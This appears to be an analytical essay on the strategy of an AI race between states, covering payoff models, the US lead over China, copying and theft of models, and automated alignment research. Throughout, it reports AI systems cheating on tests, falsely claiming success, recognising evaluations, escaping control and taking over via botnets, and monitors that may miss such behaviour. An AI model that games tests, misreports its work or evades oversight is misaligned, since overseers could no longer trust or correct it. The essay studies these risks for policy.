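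A state usually cannot be sure what its rival will do. If *q* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*q* on average, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Holding back is therefore better when

10*q* > *q* + 1

or when *q* is above 1/9. A state would need to be only a little more than 11% confident in its rival. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that inspectors could miss a good deal and an agreement would still hold.

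The threshold is low because of the payoffs Katzke and Futerman chose. In their example, a state that holds back instead of racing loses only 1 point if its rival races and gains 8 if its rival also holds back. They assume in effect that a race would be almost as bad for a state as being left behind. If the loss were 20 points, the state would need to be more than 71% confident that its rival would hold back. A government that fears subjection much more than it fears a race will therefore demand much better inspections.

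They attribute the low threshold to the large difference between the value of joint restraint, 10, and that of a race by both states, 1. But the temptation to cheat depends on the value of racing while the other state holds back. If that value were 9.5 instead of 2, a state would need to be 67% confident that the other would hold back, even with the other two values unchanged.

The more potential builders there are, the less likely they are all to hold back. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. If there were ten serious competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten would do so would be only 10.7%, just below Katzke and Futerman's threshold. Rendall and colleagues expect far fewer competitors, because only a state with advanced data centres and chip factories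 could build the first superintelligence.

### How belief about control changes the game

The value of racing while the rival holds back depends on whether the winner can control what it builds. Suppose that winning unopposed and keeping control is worth 12, joint restraint is worth 10, and losing control is worth 0. These numbers are not Katzke and Futerman's. If the probability of losing control is *p*, racing alone is worth 12 × (1 − *p*), which exceeds 10 when *p* is below 1/6. In the table, the payoffs against a racing rival stay at 1 for racing and 0 for holding back.

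| Chance of losing control | Value of racing alone | Game | Confidence in the rival needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.8 | Prisoner's dilemma | Even certainty is not enough |
| 20% | 9.6 | Trust dilemma | 71% |
| 50% | 6 | Trust dilemma | 20% |
| 83% | 2 | Trust dilemma | 11% |

Two governments with identical interests may thus rank racing and restraint differently because they disagree about a technical question, how likely they are to lose control of the system. If one believes the chance is 10%, it will race whatever the other does. The other may believe the chance is 50% and prefer joint restraint, but it will race too once it realises that its rival will, so one confident government is enough to start a race.

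In this example, racing alone has Katzke and Futerman's value of 2 only if the chance of failure is 83%. They could reply that war and the end of democracy also lower the value of winning, so loss of control need not account for the whole reduction. Still, their very low threshold holds only if a state that raced alone would probably regret it. The mean answers in the 2023 and 2024 surveys of AI researchers, 16.2% and 18%, fall on either side of 1/6. This is a coincidence of the numbers chosen here, and the surveys asked about AI in general, but the answers show that reasonable estimates can lead to either game.

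*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that cumulative risks such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation when they are added to a model of the race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum get from one game to the other by starting with payoffs that reflect the advocates' view and revising them after each part of their argument. The last column, which is not theirs, shows how confident a state must be that its rival will hold back before holding back is the better choice.

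| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Races alone | Both race | Holds back alone | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Even certainty is not enough |
| Counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Even certainty is not enough |
| Doubting that the winner will dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Holding back can at best equal racing |
| Counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Above 33% |

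Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum subtract the dangers of a race only when both states race, so the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. A state racing alone still gets a payoff of 4, although its system might escape too. Doubting the winner's dominance removes the advantage of racing alone, but the game becomes a trust dilemma only when they add the benefits of cooperation. They tell readers to attend to the order of the payoffs rather than the exact numbers, but the order changes only in these last two steps. Katzke and Futerman, who also count the danger to a lone builder, argue more directly.

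Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's reasons for doubting that the winner will dominate are easier to check. Catching up takes fewer resources than leading, partly because a competitor can train its own model on the outputs of a better one. A rival may also steal the leader's model. On a scale of five security levels, where the fifth could withstand a top-priority operation by a powerful state, they put AI companies at two or three. They also argue that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, might not help the leader. It could put the leader far ahead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, and a state without that control could not use the AI to dominate its rivals.

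### The case for racing that remains

Advocates have replies that don't depend on how the game is modelled, several of which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out and then criticise. Well-controlled AI could cure diseases and make people much richer, so every year of delay postpones those benefits. Researchers may need to work with powerful systems to learn how to align them. And if AI begins to improve itself, even a small delay could leave a state too far behind to catch up. Leopold Aschenbrenner adds that a state with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on safety.

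In her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues instead that the most dangerous time is the long period before advanced AI arrives, when states cannot tell what their rivals have or intend. The United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises under similar uncertainty between 1945 and 1962. In her view, a fast and reasonably open race would shorten this period, and the resulting AI could help governments predict how a rival would react to, say, sanctions or a blockade.

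Katzke and Futerman's argument does not refute Kreps, because she does not assume that the winner gains a decisive advantage. But her proposal requires competitors to reveal roughly how far they have progressed, and she acknowledges that a state that does so may lose out to one that keeps its progress secret. She also defines advanced AI as an engine for prediction and planning. The failures she discusses are mistaken forecasts, which protocols and testing could help contain, and she does not consider a system that resists its operators.

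A rival that will race whatever happens is the hardest case for opponents of racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is certain of facing one. They argue that such certainty is unrealistic and that racing makes a rival more likely to race. Rendall and colleagues point out that China does not obviously talk or behave in public as if it were racing to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI and concludes that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". But public evidence cannot rule out a secret programme, and China could start racing if it came to believe that the United States was doing so.

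Katzke and Futerman therefore want states to agree not to build superintelligence and to verify that they comply. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum favour cooperation and are undecided about deterrence. Rendall and colleagues also want each state to share its safety methods with rivals, as the United States shared information about locks on nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union.

### A modest cyber-defence agent

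Most of the argument does not apply to an agent that protects a ministry's network. The ministry wants to stop break-ins and has no need to defeat an army. Even a slight improvement on the last agent is useful, so the ministry does not need a sudden leap in capability, and it can test the agent on copies of its systems before relying on it. The ministry also faces no trust dilemma with the attackers, because criminals will not stop breaking in if it agrees to do without an agent.

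Haste is still a danger, because a ministry under attack may install the agent before anyone has tested it properly, as a state in a race might. The agent also still needs wide access to be useful, and that access makes it dangerous.

But the ministry can limit what the agent does on its own. In the earlier example, the agent was expected to cause $200,000 in losses a year and prevent $500,000 in losses from break-ins, a net benefit of $300,000. Suppose the ministry requires a person's approval before the agent disconnects more than a tenth of the machines. If this cuts the worst loss from $10 million to $1 million, the expected loss from the agent falls to $20,000 a year. Even if slower responses reduced the savings to $400,000, the net benefit would rise to $380,000. A state that wants superintelligence for a decisive advantage is much less able to impose such limits, because restrictions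 that kept the system from overpowering its builder might also keep it from overpowering anyone else.

Military agents fall between these cases. An AI that helps direct a battle can be worth having even if it is not decisive, and its commanders can restrict which weapons it controls. But these restrictions are a greater disadvantage than they are on a ministry's network, because an enemy may exploit every second the AI spends waiting for approval.

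Limits also work only if the agent follows them, and Rendall and colleagues cite recent cases in which AI systems knowingly broke rules meant to constrain them. A ministry may build its agent on one of the most capable general models, whose abilities go far beyond protecting a network. Its risk then depends on the model's abilities as well as the permissions the ministry grants. If competition led the model's developer to skip safety work, the ministry's agent inherits any flaws that work would have fixed.

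## The reply that a lead leaves time for safety

Advocates of racing can reply that a builder who is well ahead can move fast while its systems are too weak to do much harm, then slow down once they become dangerous. Suppose a careful state is two years ahead of a careless one. When the careful state's AI nears the point at which an escape would be a disaster, the state can spend eighteen months on tests and still finish first. If the two were level, running those tests would let the careless state finish first. In the race-to-the-precipice model, too, a longer lead lets the leader be safer.

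Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a state with a healthy lead in AI could give up part of it to work on alignment when developers are most likely to lose control. He expected that period to come when AI systems take over AI research and pack years of progress into months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a more political argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He wanted a coalition of democracies to gain an advantage in powerful AI by scaling up quickly and keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. On either view, if a careful builder refuses to race, the dangerous moment still comes and someone else reaches it first.

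The reply works only if the lead exists and the leader knows roughly how long it is. Theft and publication must not eliminate the lead. The leader has to use the time for safety rather than for getting further ahead, and the extra months of work have to make the system safer.

### Amodei's change of position

In January 2026 Amodei still wanted democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast coming changes*. By September he wanted them to slow down, for two reasons he gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire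 internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and he wants developers to gain this time by coordinating, without sacrificing the American lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But he denies that his strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

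Amodei therefore thinks it is time to slow down. The question is whether the lead is long enough to allow the year or two he wants.

### How long the lead is

Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, according to figures from the research group Epoch reported in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months across dozens of tests. Amodei estimates that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of commentary on his November essay. The top of that range only just reaches the low end of the "year or two" he hopes for.

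These figures compare models that companies have released. ChinaTalk points out that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly, so it adds about two months to the estimated American lead. The figures would not include a secret government programme in either country.

An average lead can also hide a narrower gap where it matters most. ChinaTalk finds China closest to the United States in agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software on its own. Cyber-defence agents and attackers' agents both depend on this skill. A builder that assumed it was seven months ahead might have a much smaller lead in the ability its defence needed.

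A better model also does not necessarily mean a stronger army. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the United States is supposed to lead in, by how much and for how long, and why models should matter more than manufacturing, energy or logistics. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, China hopes to make up for weaker models by putting them into robots, drones and missile-targeting systems sooner. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. The lead probably exists, but the measurements are too unreliable for a leader to plan on using exactly seven months of it.

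### What copying takes away

Judging by computing power, the lead should be longer. The think tank IFP, whose work ChinaTalk summarises, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, this should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP thinks Chinese laboratories close about half of that gap through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

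Since 16 is four doublings, each doubling of the compute ratio is worth about three and a quarter months on these figures. The table extends the estimate to other ratios by assuming that every doubling is worth the same and that copying always recovers half the lead, neither of which IFP claims.

| American compute relative to Chinese | Lead without copying | Lead if copying recovers half |
|---|---|---|
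| 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 months |
| 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 32 times | 16.3 months | 8.1 months |
| 170 times | 24 months | 12 months |

A builder would need about 170 times its rival's compute to get a full year's lead if copying continued, but only about 13 times if copying stopped. Protecting its work from being copied would therefore help it far more than buying more chips.

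Distillation is only one way to copy. ChinaTalk compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader. The laboratories can read about methods that American companies have shown to work, and buy the same training data months later at a much lower price. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* summarises a paper in which Anthropic also blames smuggled chips and the use of American chips in foreign data centres. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and would gain from tighter controls, but IFP's estimate also suggests extensive copying.

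American companies are trying to stop others from copying their models by training on the models' outputs. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says that, on early evidence, hiding its models' full reasoning and blocking suspicious users have cut the data that copiers collect by 90–99%. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around these measures. A model that writes software for a customer still has to show the code and most of the steps it takes, and a copier can train on those.

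A leader that slows down gives its rival less to copy. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues for this reason that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. If American progress stopped completely, Chinese laboratories would catch up in seven months at their present pace. ChinaTalk thinks they would be 13 or 14 months behind without American help, so catching up would take that long if they had to rely entirely on their own work. The true figure is probably between the two, because they could keep learning from existing American models.

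ChinaTalk also considers letting American companies keep building new models but requiring them to wait longer before release. This would reduce the lead little, if at all, because it would also delay anyone copying the models. But it would not protect a builder from a system that escaped during development.

### What theft takes away

Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the whole model and does not need to reconstruct it from its outputs. Aschenbrenner regarded such theft as a grave threat to his plan. If China stole the weights of an AI that could automate AI research, it could immediately start its own burst of progress, and the United States would lose its margin for safety.

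Parrack (2026) writes in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the American lead is "functionally illusory" if a rival can steal most of it overnight. Drawing on a 2024 report by RAND, a policy research organisation, he says that the leading laboratories are not on track to secure themselves against a state and would probably need help to do so. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also gave AI companies a low security rating. Nobody has shown that a state has stolen the weights of a leading model, but a successful thief would have good reason to keep quiet.

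Theft would be especially dangerous when the leader slows down, because the leader would then have a powerful system it did not yet trust. The thief would get that system with all its faults, and a thief who feared losing the race might use it without waiting for the tests.

However, a rival that steals a model's weights still needs computers to run them. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If both had equally good models, the United States could still run about nine times as many copies, enough to set several AI defenders against each attacker. This is a good argument that the United States could do without its lead in model quality. It is weaker support for the claim that a lead leaves time for safety, because a rival with a stolen model can run it straight away.

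Unlike an advocate of racing, Parrack concludes that slowing down would give laboratories time to improve their security. If he is right, a builder that rushes to get ahead may lose its lead by neglecting security.

### Whether a leader would spend the lead on safety

The seven-month lead is a national one. Amodei estimates that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, Freedom Bunker reports. A company that stopped for half a year to study its own system would probably fall behind its American competitors before China caught up. Only the government, or the companies acting together, can use the national lead for safety work. Amodei wants the government to exempt companies from antitrust law so that they can discuss limits, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) ("Anthropic's CEO wrote the same as the researcher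 who resigned").

The Trump administration has shown little wish to use the lead for safety. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Trump opposes slowing down because "whoever wins AI wins". David Sacks, formerly his AI czar, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours. Aschenbrenner would treat a lead of several months as a small reserve to use for safety, while Sacks sees its smallness as a reason not to give up any of it. The problem with the reply is that a short lead supports both views, and a longer one might encourage the leader to aim for dominance.

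A leader could avoid part of this choice by using spare compute for safety instead of giving up time. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast if the two had equally capable AI. The American laboratory could match its counterpart's research budget with 29% of its compute. If it used twice as much as its counterpart, it would still pull ahead and have 43% of its compute left for safety, security and customers. The plan is plausible in theory, but a laboratory that races other American companies has the same reason as before to use the surplus for speed.

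Slowing down may also use up less of a lead than it seems. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. If a steadier pace avoids such setbacks, it might be no slower overall than rushing.

Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, though thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges the record to be mixed. Amodei also concedes that while a leading company has more influence over how carefully others work, "being ahead also accelerates the field". Its discoveries spread, and thezvi argues that its race towards superintelligence induces others to race too. The effort that creates the lead can therefore bring the dangerous moment closer for everyone. If a builder gains three months on its rival but the whole field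 reaches that moment a year earlier, the builder has a longer lead but nonetheless a year less to prepare.

The New Indian Express article *Who gets to set AI's speed?* accuses Amodei of asking the United States to both slow down and widen its lead. The two aims need not conflict, because export controls can widen the lead by slowing China. But the article also cites a two-player model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the leader may pause while the laggard sprints to catch up. In that model, cutting off the laggard's chips does not end the sprint. The laggard stops when it comes to believe that a catastrophe would be worse than it had thought, so it is important to know how bad China believes a catastrophe would be.

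### Whether China is racing

China is clearly trying to keep up, but the evidence that it is racing towards superintelligence is much weaker. Astral Codex Ten describes a fast-follower strategy in which China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chips, accepts models one or two years behind America's in the meantime, and concentrates on using them. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes programmes such as "AI Plus", which aim to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, education and government services. Most leading Chinese companies also let anyone download their best models, as 80,000 Hours notes. They would be unlikely to do this if they were pursuing a secret and decisive weapon.

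Astral Codex Ten's further claim that the Chinese don't really believe in superintelligence or in AI that improves itself is too sweeping. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, China's cyberspace regulator published a framework in 2024 that did not rule out an AI that copies itself and competes with humans for control, and a 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden "leap" in intelligence. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control". Guidelines issued in May require developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by AI agents.

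Officials who take such a leap seriously might avoid superintelligence out of fear of it, or pursue it for fear that America will get there first. We cannot tell from public statements which motive would prevail. Brookings reports that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both attack and defence. ChinaTalk describes a copying campaign by Alibaba that drew 151 million exchanges from American models and targeted software engineering and long tasks. A state in a race would want to do this, but so would a company that has products to sell but too few chips.

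China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that advanced American models could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, The Straits Times reports. He called for stronger AI security. The same worry leads American officials to want a defensive AI. Each extension of the American lead strengthens that worry in China, which could push China to race for the lead instead of following.

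### What the extra months would have to achieve

Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because developers would not have known what to do with the time. Studying the models available then to prevent later dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these behaviors directly. This supports Aschenbrenner's idea of saving time for safety work late in development, when the systems under study most resemble the dangerous ones.

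Amodei would use the time for alignment, testing, more reliable operations and interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build its successors, Freedom Bunker reports. If each wait delayed the next model by its full length and China did not slow down, a seven-month lead would be gone by the third or fourth model.

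Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much time would be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. The existing lead might cover much of the time needed if Amodei's estimate of a year or two is right, but it covers very little if Lifland is right, and sprinting to add a few months would then barely help. Neither has a measurement that would settle this, and ChinaTalk and Parrack address whether the lead would survive a slowdown, not whether the time would make AI safe.

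A builder would also need a way to tell when it had waited long enough. If an agent makes no attempt to escape in 1,000 independent trials, the builder can be 95% confident that it would try in fewer than about 0.3% of such trials. Over a million similar tasks, that still allows for up to almost 3,000 attempts. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million trials without an attempt. Even those would prove little if the agent recognised the trials and behaved differently in real use.

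Interpretability could in principle reveal dangerous goals that an agent hides in tests. But according to Infobae, Amodei says researchers still understand only a tiny fraction of what goes on inside the models. A builder might therefore spend months looking for such goals, find none, and still not know whether the agent has any. Rendall and colleagues warn that apparent success in aligning an AI could make governments and companies complacent.

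The builder can at least decide in advance which test results would make it wait longer, and let outsiders check those results. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has delayed training its next model. According to Freedom Bunker, it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. A state that fears a rival may not feel able to make such a promise. If its lead runs out while tests are still finding faults, it must either deploy a system it knows to be unsafe or let the rival go first, a choice the lead was supposed to help it avoid.

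## The reply that alignment can be solved at speed

A builder whose lead runs out would have an easier choice if it could already trust its system. Some advocates of racing therefore count on alignment methods improving about as quickly as the systems themselves.

This reply answers the worry only if alignment is solvable, developers can solve it in the time a race leaves, and a builder in a hurry actually pays for the work. People often argue for one of these claims and take the others for granted. A government might be 90% sure that alignment is solvable, 60% sure that developers can solve it in time if it is, and 60% sure that its own project will pay for the work if both are true. The chance that all three claims hold is then only about 32%.

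### What counts as a solution

Researchers disagree widely about how hard alignment is. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) quotes Anthropic's view that making advanced AI safe could be anything from very easy to impossible. Researchers also disagree about what a solution would be. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) criticises the idea that developers can solve alignment once and for all and then carry on building. It argues that how well an AI system follows people's intentions depends on its surroundings, which keep changing, and so calls for political and institutional controls alongside the technical work.

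This objection applies strongly to defensive systems, because attackers deliberately change the conditions these systems face. An agent that behaved well in March may in June receive a kind of forged instruction that nobody had thought to test. For its builder, solving alignment means keeping the probability of an escape low for as long as the system runs. That is a more modest aim than a permanent solution, but it requires continued effort from the builder.

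Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argued in January 2026 that alignment increasingly looks solvable. In *Alignment is not solved*, he recalls being nervous in early 2025 because developers were using far more reinforcement learning, and several of the resulting models cheated on coding tests or deceived people. By the end of the year, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did much better in automated audits. In these audits, one AI system puts a model in a tempting situation, such as working as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and another grades what the model does. Leike was especially encouraged by how little effort the improvement took. With some extra training data, Anthropic reduced one serious kind of misbehaviour by AI agents to almost zero.

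Leike thinks models' ability to recognise tests explains only a small part of the progress at Anthropic, because Opus 4.5 became less misaligned even after the company removed training data that strengthened this ability. He does not vouch for other companies' models. Audits also become less informative when developers use them to decide what to fix. A developer that keeps training a model until the audit finds nothing has removed the faults the audit can detect, but has learned much less about the rest.

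Even if the audits are right, better-behaved models may not be less dangerous. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) accepts that more capable models have been better aligned, but judges the improvement too small to match the higher stakes. In the inequality used earlier, *p* falls while *L* rises. If a new model is half as likely to escape but would do three times as much damage, the expected loss is 50% higher.

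Leike agrees that the hardest part remains unsolved. People can still read and understand what today's models do, but they may not be able to do so with a superintelligence. He argues that people only need an AI system that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. That system can then work on aligning its more capable successors.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

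Anthropic has tried this on problems where a method's success can be scored. Its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using a much weaker one. The weak model stood in for people who may one day have to supervise an AI system more capable than they are. A method scored 0 if the strong model ended up no better than the weak one, and 1 if it did as well as it could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

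Their best method also worked on mathematics, with a score of 0.94, and less well on programming, with 0.47. But it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic used it to train Claude Sonnet 4 on its production systems. Anthropic tried only one method there and scored it in a simple way, so the failure may not mean much. Still, a builder needs methods that work on the system it will deploy.

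Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 a broader task. They chose ten failures that public tests can already measure:

- agreeing with a user's mistakes
- complying with harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak
- obeying instructions hidden in data
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source does not support
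- social bias
- violating privacy
- exploiting a flawed measure of success
- hiding uncertainty

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then used the method to train a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program measured how much the method had closed the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model. A method scored zero unless it improved the model's results on every one of the three to five tests. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

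Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, they also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and they still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents optimised for a single test, their methods did not generalise. A builder therefore needs several good tests for each failure before it can hand the search to AI.

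For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and each researcher had up to eight hours to develop one. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

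The comparison is biased in the agents' favor, because they could see their scores and try again, while the human researchers had to submit their ideas untested. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the human proposals closed 20%, but Anthropic says the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest. They suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine what the agents find.

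The agents did no better when they started from a human idea, so they may not need experienced researchers to set their direction. But they mostly refined published methods. For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users, 98% of their proposals used the same known technique. When Chen and colleagues accepted only novel proposals, the winning method did better in an open-ended audit of power seeking and worse in one of sycophancy. The study is good evidence that AI can improve known methods, but weaker evidence that it can invent the new ones that aligning a superintelligence may require.

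The last experiment comes closest to Leike's plan. Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct all ten failures in an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours, it found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. However, the two models were close in ability, at 156 and 158 on an index of general capability, and the early version had already received some alignment training. Anthropic calls the method about 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure, but that procedure has to correct a much wider range of faults.

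A monitor found cheating in 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 attempts, and Chen and colleagues excluded those results. Anthropic warns that such monitoring may fail with future models because it relies on misbehaviour showing up in their written reasoning.

Chen and colleagues do not claim that their results apply to research that is hard to check, or that good test scores guarantee good behaviour in use. They also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which the builder of a defensive agent would probably use to make it better at fighting intruders. The study first appeared on Anthropic's blog as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

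### Convincing research that is wrong

A builder may not notice when its alignment research has failed. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine a plan in which each generation of AI researchers helps to judge whether the next is safe. They argue that even if none of these systems deliberately sabotages the work, the plan could produce a convincing safety assessment for a dangerously misaligned system. A builder that believes this assessment will deploy a system it might have held back had it known that it had not solved alignment.

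Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute trace the problem to the fact that developers cannot safely give a powerful AI system the chance to do serious harm and see whether it does. Developers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply. Experts often get such judgements wrong. An AI system that does alignment research and was trained to win human approval will also tend to make the mistakes that people are least likely to catch. Errors like these may be corrected only after a system has escaped, whereas in most sciences later experiments correct them.

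Combining the evidence can go wrong even if every study is sound. Take five tests that each miss a dangerous system 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five will miss it only about once in 3,100 cases. But suppose each test still misses 20% overall, and there is a 10% chance that a shared mistaken assumption makes them all fail. All five will then miss about one dangerous system in ten. Bowkis and colleagues expect research by AI systems to share more errors than human research does, because the systems have the same weights, data and training.

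Errors can also build up over generations. If each generation has a 5% chance of producing a misaligned successor that passes its assessment, the chance of this happening at least once in ten generations is about 40%. A fast race leaves people less time between generations to find the mistake.

Leike is more hopeful because developers have found ways to measure progress in several areas of alignment. Where they lack such measures, he suggests they write detailed criteria, have AI systems optimise for them, and refine the criteria when the results disappoint. The systems could also repeat their most interesting experiments many times, which would expose lucky results but not an assumption that the same system gets wrong every time. Leike acknowledges that Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on training AI for tasks that are hard to judge, and that it does not really know why.

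Current models still have serious faults that may not show up in a good average score. Bowkis and colleagues cite company figures showing that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. Either would be a bad fault in a defensive agent, because a ministry may well ask it to secure a network that it cannot secure.

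### How much work fits into the time available

Whether developers can finish in time depends on how much each month of safety work achieves and how much of it still applies to the next, stronger model. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) includes both factors in a model of a single laboratory. The model keeps the main assumptions of Gan's race model, including the 75% risk at full speed. A year of safety research with 5% of the compute again leaves about 36% of the later danger, and a second year reduces the remainder by the same proportion.

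The table shows how much danger remains if only part of what the laboratory learns carries over to the stronger model. It uses Gan's formula, but the calculations are not from the paper.

| Share of knowledge that carries over | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60% | 36% | 13% |
| Half | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| A tenth | 95% | 90% | 81% |

If only half the knowledge transfers to a stronger model, a builder needs twice as long to make that model equally safe. Less productive research also lengthens the work. Experiments on transfer have had mixed results. The remedies that Chen and colleagues' agents found still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, but the best method from Anthropic's earlier trial did not help Sonnet 4. Neither study tested transfer to a model that people could no longer understand.

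More compute can replace only some of the missing time. In Gan's model, half of what a laboratory learns at its usual pace comes from experience, such as studying models already in use, and needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of the compute used. To learn in six months what would normally take twelve, the laboratory has to triple the rate of the learning that depends on compute, which requires nine times as much compute. Safety research would then need 45% of the laboratory's compute instead of 5%. Even if it used all of the laboratory's compute, a year's learning would still take about 4.4 months.

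Gan also works out what a laboratory could achieve if it moved compute from its customers to safety, without slowing its capability research. The table gives results for constant shares of compute, with capability research always at 50%.

| Compute for safety | Compute for customers | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45% | 75% |
| 15% | 35% | 58% |
| 31% | 19% | 41% |
| 46% | 4% | 31% |

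A builder can therefore greatly reduce its risk at full speed, but in this model it cannot make the risk small. For the same total sacrifice as in the second row, a laboratory could lower the risk from 58% to 51% by spending more than a third of its compute on safety at the start and returning to 5% halfway through the rise in capability. Early spending helps more because the knowledge gained reduces the risk at every later stage. If the laboratory also slows down by cutting capability research, the risk in the last row falls from 31% to 20% for the same loss to customers, in the more favourable of Gan's two main cases. The delay is at most 5.5 months.

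These figures, like those in the race model, depend on assumptions that nobody has measured. If full speed would bring a 25% risk instead of 75%, the well-timed plan reduces it to 14%. Gan also tries a case in which safety research is weak, carries over poorly to stronger models and also speeds up capability. In that case, a plan with the same budget leaves a 98% risk. Yet the best way to divide the compute hardly depends on how productive safety work is, as long as that work does not also advance capability. Under that condition, a builder can plan its safety budget without knowing how well the research will work, but it needs to know this to judge whether the budget makes building acceptable.

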